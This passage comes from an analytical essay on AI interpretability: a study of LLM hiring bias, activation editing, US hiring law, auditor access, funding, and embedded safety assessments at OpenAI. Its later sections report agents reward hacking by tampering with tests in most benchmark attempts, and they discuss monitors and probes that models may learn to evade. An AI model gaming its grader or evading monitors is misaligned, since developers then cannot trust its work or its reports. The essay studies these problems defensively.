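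Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompts were short and gave little context, like those of earlier studies, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. In other prompts, they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

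The gaps returned even though the prompt still contained the warnings. With Meta's company description, the three closed models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Averaged over the four warnings, the gaps reached 12 points, and they reached 15 for some combinations of model, company and warning. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

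A gap of this size could fall above or below the four-fifths line, depending on how selective the model is. Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates in the realistic setting. An 11-point gap around that average means rates of roughly 45% and 34%, a ratio of 0.76. Gemma-2 27B accepted about 80%, so the same gap would give a ratio of 0.87.

Karvonen and Marks did not find out why the warnings stopped working. They suspected the diversity language in Meta's description, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. The wording of the warnings was probably not the cause either, since one of them explicitly ruled out both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. The experiments do show that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably, so an employer who tests one prompt learns little about how the model will behave with another. Asking the closed models for brief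 reasoning before the answer made the gap disappear, and adding the demand for the top 10% brought it back.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case, it evaluated the same résumé, with about 20 years of military IT work, under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It judged Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but rejected Baker, citing an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

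### Editing race and sex out of the activations

The researchers next tried to remove the bias from the inside. For each trait they computed a direction in the standard way, as a difference between two groups' average activations, using short artificial passages about people of different races and sexes. They rescaled it to a direction *u* of length 1. They also computed *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' positions along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *h* with

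h − (u·h − b)u,

which moves it to the midpoint and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* unchanged. If the average for one group lies at 3 along *u* and the average for the other at 5, then *b* is 4, and every candidate ends up at 4. The researchers did this for race and sex together, at every token and in every layer.

They chose the midpoint because a simpler edit, setting the position to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. They could try it only on the open models.

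The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a general test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

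Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of the bias, but that seems too small an effect to explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. The largest racial gap they report for the open models with Meta's description is 11 points, and closing it by raising the less favoured race to the other's rate would lift the average by only 5.5 points. The gaps between the sexes were generally smaller, so closing them the same way would usually add less than another 5.5 points. The edit probably made the model more lenient as well as fairer, and an employer would notice the leniency before noticing the bias.

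The study's design also limits its findings. The résumés came from one occupation, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. The study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and did not include age or disability.

### Other attempts to steer bias away

Anthropic had tried something similar a year earlier, with less success. It had already found features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers turned it up. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether turning features up or down could also reduce social bias. According to the short summary *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, the researchers tested 29 features related to bias. One feature, for neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse.

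Other features had effects that their names did not suggest. For example, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's score for age bias, and strong steering up or down damaged the model's general abilities. Overlap between the features' directions would explain both problems.

Later work has had mixed results on new material. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight steering directions, each for a different kind of bias. They used part of BBQ, a question set that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Steering reduced bias more than prompting did in all their comparisons, but the average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third, StereoSet. By comparison, Karvonen and Marks did well, since their directions came from artificial paragraphs and still worked on real résumés.

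In medicine, a model's features can help reveal racial bias, but using them to correct it is hard. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2 models and found a feature associated with Black patients. It was active on phrases such as "African American" but also on the word "incarceration". When the researchers turned it up, the model judged a patient more likely to become belligerent. Turning it down reduced bias in simple tests but had much less effect in realistic clinical tasks.

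A hospital would not have learned about the link with incarceration by comparing outcomes. An auditor who knows about the link can test for it without the autoencoder, for instance by checking whether the model assesses a patient's pain differently when a note mentions time in prison.

Sparse autoencoders also got early credit for removing gender bias from a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier had learned from biased data, and researchers disabled the features that seemed to concern gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to show that the method is useful, because features that respond to particular words are enough. If so, deleting words such as "she" from the biographies might have worked about as well.

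### Does the audit need the model's internals?

Karvonen and Marks found every gap by changing names and counting answers, which anyone who can send prompts to a model can do without access to its internals. They also tried to predict from the internals which models would be biased, using a sparse autoencoder to rank features by their influence on the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features near the top seemed to show larger gaps later. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and the same approach did not consistently predict which warnings would fail. They reported this analysis as exploratory.

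Access to the model's internals helped more with removing the bias than with finding it. Editing activations clearly beat prompting, which is what most employers would try. But a better black-box method is to delete the details that reveal a candidate's race and sex before the model sees the résumé. In the main experiments, these were only the name, the pronouns and an email address. Without them the two versions of the résumé are identical, so the gap is zero. Deleting them costs almost nothing and doesn't reduce accuracy.

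Deletion works less well when other details reveal the trait. Karvonen and Marks tested this with anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college alumni network. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, while others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the résumés that named Howard or Morehouse. Deleting colleges too would remove information that is often relevant to the job, and a long résumé may contain dozens of weaker clues.

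Reading the model's internals adds evidence that outcomes and paired tests can't easily supply. A preference for Howard might reflect race or something else about the university, and swapping one college for another changes everything about them at once. When the researchers applied their race direction, which they had built without using any colleges, most of the preference disappeared. That suggests the model had inferred race and acted on it. The evidence is not conclusive, since the direction may carry other information correlated with race, but comparing Howard with Georgetown would not have shown even this much.

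Paired tests and outcome statistics detect bias more cheaply and directly than interpretability methods do. But editing activations is the most promising method tested so far for removing the effect of traits that a model infers from legitimate details, at least for employers whose tools run on open models or whose suppliers are willing to do the editing.

### What US law asks after the changes of 2026

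US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without a good enough job-related reason. Neither rule depends on what a model represents. A paired test is directly relevant to disparate treatment, and selection rates are relevant to disparate impact.

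The five-year employment rule would raise a question of disparate impact, and the employer would have to show that the job requires five unbroken years of employment. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the law requires the same of any screening device, including AI. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these rules. An account of a model's internals could help an employer explain what a tool measures, but could not show that the job requires it.

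Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission dropped them in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. These are apparently the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

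The EEOC is also ending much of its data collection. In July 2026 it proposed to end the yearly reports in which tens of thousands of private employers list their workers' race and sex (ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026)). It had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. In December it voted 2–1 to stop collecting them (Hsu's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026)).

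The Civil Rights Act itself has not changed, so rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact. But an employer that expects no federal inquiry has less reason to pay for even a cheap audit of outcomes. Disparate treatment remains a federal concern, and the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found would raise that concern, because the Act also protects White and male applicants. Although disparate treatment is about the reasons for a decision, it doesn't clearly favour interpretability, because a paired test is already strong evidence that a name changed the decision, and a model's activations can't show what the employer intended.

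New York City's Local Law 144 was the first US law to regulate automated hiring tools in order to combat discrimination, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). It requires an auditor to divide the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by that of the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary, but no ratio counts as a failure, and the auditor doesn't have to examine how the tool works. The tool that invited 45% of women and 60% of men could stay in use after this audit.

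The city may start enforcing the law more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department that enforces it has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More enforcement would bring more audits of the same kind, which don't require a probe.

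Colorado has moved away from auditing. Its AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the next month the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty to avoid discrimination, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

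From 1 January 2027, companies in Colorado must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. After a refusal, they must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to correct inaccurate data, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. These disclosure duties replace a duty that would have created work for bias auditors. Enforcement will probably start gently. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

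California gives employers a better reason to test. Under rules that also start on 1 January 2027, a business must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on the exception needs evidence, but selection rates and paired tests should provide most of it.

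### Access for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely get white-box access. In hiring, an employer often buys a tool from a vendor that rents a language model from a developer. The employer commissions the audit, but both it and the vendor may lack the model's weights.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that audits are much weaker when auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Such an auditor finds only the failures that those inputs happen to trigger, and learns little about their cause or how to repair them. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, read and edit activations, and fine-tune the model to see what it could easily be trained to do. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which means seeing documents about the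 training data and the results of the company's own tests.

Karvonen and Marks's results support part of this. Their bare prompts, which resembled the standard tests, detected almost no bias in any model, although all of them were biased. More realistic prompts were enough to reveal the bias, including in closed models. A hiring auditor mainly wants to know how a tool treats ordinary applicants, and a large sample of realistic applications can show that. The argument for white-box access is stronger where a single rare failure matters, as in evaluations of dangerous behaviour.

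Developers reply that their weights are trade secrets and that every extra copy is a security risk. The security risk is real, because a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. A thief could run it without paying and remove its safeguards with further training.

Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor doesn't need a copy of the model. The developer can run the auditor's code on its own computers, or let the auditor work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. For the edit that Karvonen and Marks used, the auditor would need to take away only one direction per layer. In a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, that is 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers, or about one for every 107,000 weights.

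This largely addresses the fear of theft, but it leaves the developer in control. The auditor must trust that the model in the secure room is the one customers use. The developer can see which tests the auditor runs and can train the next version to pass them. A confidentiality agreement may also stop the auditor from publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work. An employer can avoid these problems by choosing a tool built on an open model, which any auditor can download and edit.

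An auditor who can negotiate only one more kind of access should usually ask for the vendor's records of real applications and decisions. Unlike the weights, those records would show which prompts the tool actually receives, and the gaps Karvonen and Marks found depended heavily on the details of the prompts.

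## Who pays for the research, and for which reason

A motive supports interpretability research only if somebody who has that motive buys the research instead of something cheaper. New York's hiring law, for example, creates paid work for auditors who count outcomes, but almost none for people who study a model's internals. The table lists the clearest buyers and partners for each of the six motives.

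| Motive | Buyers and partners | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Prima Mente, Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic | Studies of models trained on DNA |
| Debugging | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Their own research teams and, at OpenAI, help from Goodfire |
| Reliability | Rakuten, Google | Probes that run inside a product |
| Explanation | Lenders | Mostly simple scorecards and post-hoc tools |
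| Liability | No clear buyer | – |
| Bias audits | Employers in New York City | Comparisons of selection rates |

An applicant who is refused a loan might benefit from a true explanation, but the lender chooses and pays for the tools. Financial firms that buy interpretability may want it for something else. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, which invested in Goodfire, write that Goodfire's tools are valuable where explainability is critical, but the financial work they mention is "highly targeted and efficient model tuning". Tuning may give a lender a better model, but it doesn't produce reasons to put in a refusal letter.

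### The AI companies' own teams

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ interpretability researchers but don't publish separate budgets for them. Computing can be a small part of the cost. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 576 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments presumably cost far more.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the research mainly by pointing to the dangers of powerful AI. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use the research commercially, especially in industries where explaining decisions is particularly valuable.

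The same research often serves both commercial and safety purposes. Anthropic's autoencoder helped researchers trace a language fault to bad training data and measure how often a model recognised a safety test. Suppose a team costs $20 million a year and saves its company $12 million in debugging. The company will keep the team if it values the safety work at $8 million or more. Without any concern about catastrophe, it would cut the team or give it cheaper tasks. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they would keep their interpretability teams without that concern.

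### Goodfire's investors and customers

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. It announced the first, a $7 million round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, in August 2024. In the announcement on Business Wire, it gave a commercial reason, citing a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had experienced at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. The survey is evidence that companies need more reliable models, but not that reading internals is the best way to get them.

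Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Anthropic took part. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, an investor at Menlo spoke of helping businesses understand and control their AI systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a safety reason, calling interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. Both investors were funding the same product, a platform called Ember that lets customers inspect a model's features and use them to change its behaviour.

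B Capital led a $150 million round in February 2026 that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two lines of business. One is tools for shaping language models, finding their faults and monitoring them in use. Goodfire says it halved one model's invented facts by using interpretability in training. The other is scientific discovery. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names Prima Mente as one of the first customers, and Goodfire is also working with Mayo Clinic to find out what genomics models have learned.

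Neither of the two larger announcements gives Goodfire's revenue, so the sums reflect what investors expect customers to spend, and customers may have spent much less so far. If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, the February 2026 investors bought 12% of the company. They will profit only if Goodfire's sales are large, and those sales could come from a probe for phone numbers as easily as from basic research.

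The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher who argues that single neurons are mostly readable.

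The talks are the strongest sign yet that a serious fault can create demand for interpretability, although OpenAI apparently managed to investigate the fault without it. But $5 billion is a poor measure of what the tools are worth for debugging, because the acquisition, which Goodfire reportedly rejected, would also have brought OpenAI scarce researchers and kept them from its competitors.

Guide Labs, a much smaller company, raised about $9 million in 2024 to build language models designed to be easier to interpret. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of concepts that people can inspect. This applies some of Rudin's advice to language models, although a model with 8 billion weights is not simple. If customers came to prefer such models, they would need fewer tools for explaining opaque ones.

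### Four assessors inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, is investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.

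Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor and debug training runs. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of the findings. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

An assessor that also sells tools has two conflicts of interest. It may soften its findings to keep a valuable customer. It may also exaggerate faults that its tools can detect, or credit the tools with finding faults that a cheaper method would have found. Both conflicts matter less if Goodfire is a contractor, since OpenAI's engineers can check whether a suggested repair works, but much more if the public treats Goodfire's findings as independent assurance that a model is safe.

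The possibility of a sale makes the first conflict worse. Suppose Goodfire is worth $2 billion on its own, and a harsh report would lower the chance of a later $5 billion sale by one percentage point. The report would then cost its owners an expected

0.01 × ($5 billion − $2 billion) = $30 million.

That could easily exceed any fee for a few researchers' time. Goodfire has reportedly refused to sell, which suggests that its owners may not think this way. One of those owners, Anthropic, is also one of OpenAI's main competitors and could gain from a harsh report.

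OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosure lets readers discount a biased finding but doesn't remove the bias. A cooling-off period normally makes someone wait before taking a related job or contract. This weakens the hope of a reward, but a company that already sells tools keeps its commercial interest. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on outside testing, as Stan Ventures summarised it, assessors could receive money or subsidised computing, but neither could depend on whether their findings were positive. Even under that rule, an assessor that wants another contract has a reason to please OpenAI.

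*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce embeds there and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also says it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions.

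Critics are more worried about limits on access than about payment. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too much to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

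Like Goodfire, Apollo markets a product, a monitoring tool called Watcher. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has a stricter funding policy. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports two ideas that Brundage raised for funding audits on a large scale. Companies could pay into a common fund, or a rule could let them "pay but not select".

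There is good evidence for separating the payment of auditors from their selection. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random selection would achieve alone. Checks would also be harder in interpretability research, because an interpretation of activations is harder to repeat than a measurement at a chimney.

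### Public money and charity

The US government paid for research on explainable AI long before Goodfire existed. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme from 2017 to 2021 to help soldiers and analysts understand, and appropriately trust, the AI systems they worked with. It funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation.

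In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The preference alone is weak evidence of usefulness, because people can like a false explanation. Much of the work concerned explanations of single decisions rather than the inner workings of large language models, so it provides little evidence about current tools.

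The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, but did not propose a budget for it. It argued that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake.

The fullest version of this argument is a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It warns that officials won't adopt AI systems they consider unreliable. It argues that interpretability could make the systems more reliable, for example by helping engineers update old facts, remove memorised secrets and block attempts to get around safeguards. The United States could then use AI in high-stakes work sooner than its rivals. To speed this up, the memo proposes grants, tax credits, prizes and a commitment by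 agencies to buy interpretability platforms early.

The claim that opacity is holding back adoption is the weak step in the argument. In its February 2026 announcement, Goodfire complains that models already write large amounts of production code and have entered military use although nobody understands their decisions. Buyers evidently accept a lot of opacity when a system seems to work. The memo is more convincing about uses that officials have so far avoided, but even for those uses, officials may care more about a record of reliable performance than about how the system works internally.

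The memo also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems and count a lack of understanding against a system when they compare bids. Agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that such a measure is difficult to define. Without a good one, the preference could reward the vendor with the most persuasive explanations. The memo thanks Lee Sharkey, who now works at Goodfire, for comments. That connection doesn't refute the proposals, but agencies should know that people who advise them on buying interpretability platforms may have an interest in the sale.

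Competitiveness also conflicts with open science. If American researchers publish a method, Chinese companies can use it the next day, just as American researchers study Alibaba's Qwen models. Secrecy would preserve the advantage but also keep the method from other American laboratories. A government that wants a national lead would therefore fund different projects from one that wants the knowledge to spread, or at least set different rules on publication.

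Charitable money for interpretability comes largely from funders worried about catastrophe. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety, with interpretability among many eligible subjects. Even the full amount is less than a third of Goodfire's latest funding round. Charity also supports some research done for scientific reasons, because the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, is a nonprofit that relies on donors.

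### Would companies fund too little basic research?

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be excluded. A published finding about how neurons represent concepts fits this definition well. Suppose the finding costs $10 million and would save each of five AI companies $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but a company that paid for the research alone would lose $6 million, while its four competitors would each save $4 million without paying. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

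A large company can have reason to fund the research alone. If the finding would save it $12 million, it will pay the $10 million even if everybody else benefits too. Companies can also keep a finding secret or sell a tool based on it.

Companies tend to do too little research when most of the benefit goes to others. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated that research by US companies was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. This is an average across many industries, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is in interpretability.

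Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published much of the field's basic research, including work on superposition and AlphaZero's chess concepts, so companies do fund some of it. Their reasons may include recruitment, reputation and safety. If safety accounts for most of the spending, publishing the research now doesn't show that they would do so for commercial reasons alone. A fair test would compare budgets at companies that differ in their concern about catastrophe but would gain equally from the research, but those budgets aren't public.

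Vendors seem least likely to fund tests that could make their own products look unnecessary. The experiments in which plain probes beat sparse autoencoders saved other engineers time and money, but a company that mainly sold an autoencoder would have had little reason to run them. Goodfire is an exception and deserves credit for publishing the comparison in which a small fine-tuned model matched or beat its probe for Rakuten. Independent baseline tests still look like a better use of public money than another commercial platform.

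Shared equipment is another good candidate for public funding. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the internals of large open models over the internet. University groups can use it to run experiments on models too big for their own computers. Hundreds of researchers can use the same system, but a single company would gain little from providing it.

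### Does commercial money add researchers?

Goodfire's investors could help safety research by paying for people and tools that the field would not otherwise have. They could also harm it by hiring people away from safety work. Glein and colleagues list Apollo Research, DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford and Harvard among the places Goodfire has hired from. Apollo Research (2024) reported that its interpretability team had published three papers and was starting to explore ways to detect deception from a model's internals. Sharkey, who helped found Apollo, later joined Goodfire.

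Research can continue after researchers change employers. Apollo's researchers had worked on a method for splitting a network's weights into simpler components, and Goodfire published a more scalable version in 2025. Goodfire has also built software for collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights, which few universities could afford. Some of its researchers will now study OpenAI's training runs, so commercial funding has given them access they might not have had at a nonprofit.

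Goodfire's fellowship programme and guest lectures at Stanford could bring new people into the field, but its staff include professors on leave who might otherwise be training students. Gofman and Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* that students founded fewer AI companies after AI professors left their universities for industry. They didn't study interpretability or safety, and professors on leave may return, so the finding is only a reason to consider lost teaching a possible drawback.

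More money can also raise salaries without adding many researchers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that government spending had this effect. Training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in funding partly goes to higher pay for existing scientists. The effect may be weaker in interpretability, because programmers and physicists can move into it fairly quickly. If pay does rise, a nonprofit with a fixed budget can employ fewer researchers.

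The net effect on safety depends on what people do after they are hired. Suppose a company employs 40 researchers, 15 of whom would otherwise have worked full-time on safety. If those 15 now spend half their time on customers' projects, safety work loses the equivalent of 7.5 people. The other 25 would have worked on something unrelated, so any safety work they do is a gain. They must spend

7.5 / 25 = 30%

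of their time on it to make up for the loss. At 20%, the field would be 2.5 people worse off, and at 40% it would be 2.5 people better off.

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed for this calculation for a real company. Lists of former employers show where researchers came from, but not what they would have done had they stayed or how they divide their time now. Goodfire could provide some of the missing figures by reporting how much time its researchers spend on customer work, basic research and safety.

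## What buyers need and what safety needs

An hour that a Goodfire researcher spends on a customer's project also helps safety if the customer and safety researchers need the same things, but often they don't. Safety researchers worry that a powerful model might pursue aims its developers never intended and behave well when anyone is checking, whereas a bank or a hospital mostly worries about mistakes it has already seen.

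The table compares what the two groups ask of interpretability.

| | Safety researchers | Buyers, regulators and scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Faults to find | Ones that nobody has listed | Known ones, such as leaked phone numbers or unequal selection rates |
| Concealment | The model may hide its aims | Nobody expects the model to hide anything |
| Evidence that a method works | An estimate of what it misses | Good average results on labelled examples, at low cost |
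| Models covered | The strongest, including unreleased ones | Often smaller or specialised ones |
| Role in training | Some measurements stay out of it | Any use that improves the product |

A *held-out check* is a measurement that developers keep out of training so that passing it remains evidence about the model. If they train a model until a probe stops flagging it, the model may have learned only to get past the probe.

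Estimating what a method misses is probably the hardest of these demands. A customer can do it by running a monitor on labelled examples, but nobody can label faults that nobody has thought of. Ecologists counting fish have a partial solution. Suppose one audit finds 40 faults in a model, and a second audit using a different method finds 30, of which 20 were also among the 40. The first audit found two-thirds of the second audit's faults. If it found two-thirds of all the faults, there are

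40 / (2/3) = 60

in total. The two audits found 50 different faults, so they missed about ten. But this assumes that a fault hidden from one method is no more likely than any other to be hidden from the second. If the model conceals 500 more faults from both audits, the estimate is still 60.

### Probes for reward hacking

Developers train AI agents on tasks that a program can grade. *Reward hacking* means getting a good grade without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key or tampering with the tests. This is a commercial problem, because code that passes its tests may still not work. It may also be a safety problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models that learn to cheat may go on to deceive people, sabotage research or attack computer systems.

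Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) first measured how common reward hacking is. The researchers ran three of the strongest open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found it in 50 to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

Those rates are high partly because Goodfire describes the behaviour broadly. It includes copying a solution from memory despite instructions to work it out, which is plainly cheating. It also includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a customer might not mind if the resulting code works.

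To find a signal inside the models, the researchers wrote simple artificial code examples and computed a direction from them, using the same method as for steering. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage closely resembles the artificial examples, so the direction probably represents something general about gaming a measure.

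Goodfire reports that its probes worked well on data outside their training set and caught cheating that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. The direction a probe detects may accompany cheating without causing it, but the correlation is enough for monitoring.

A probe on an agent's own activations avoids nearly all the cost of having a language-model judge read its transcripts, and the saving could be large. Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens per transcript and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a judge would cost nearly $1 million to run on all of them. Agents' transcripts can be much longer, and at 100,000 tokens each the cost would be about $48 million.

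An AI company could use the alarms to pause an agent in the middle of a hack. It could also find broken or impossible training tasks, which reward cheating, and fix them before training continues. A company would want to do both even if it cared only about selling a better coding assistant.

The probes meet a buyer's needs more fully than a safety researcher's. Someone had to think of reward hacking and write examples of it before the probes could detect it, so the method finds new instances of a known fault. The results also come from models that nobody had trained to avoid the probe. Hu and colleagues warn that monitors that read a model's text can stop detecting reward hacking when developers use the monitors' verdicts in training. Whether probes would keep working longer is a separate question.

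### Tools, staff and access that carry over

Work for customers can help safety even when safety researchers have no interest in the problem the customer wants fixed. A probe for phone numbers and a probe for deception need the same software to collect activations from a running model. An engineer who learns from a failed product that a probe fails on long prompts will know to check for that when using a probe to guard against a more serious problem.

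Legal and commercial pressure could also give outsiders access to developers' models. A secure room that a developer builds for a bank's auditors could later serve safety evaluators. However, buyers can often manage with open models. Rakuten reads its messages with Llama 3.1 8B, and a hospital studying blood samples has no use for the internals of an unreleased model at OpenAI. Customer demand may therefore produce good tools without giving safety researchers access to the models that worry them most.

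### Access to models that recognise a test

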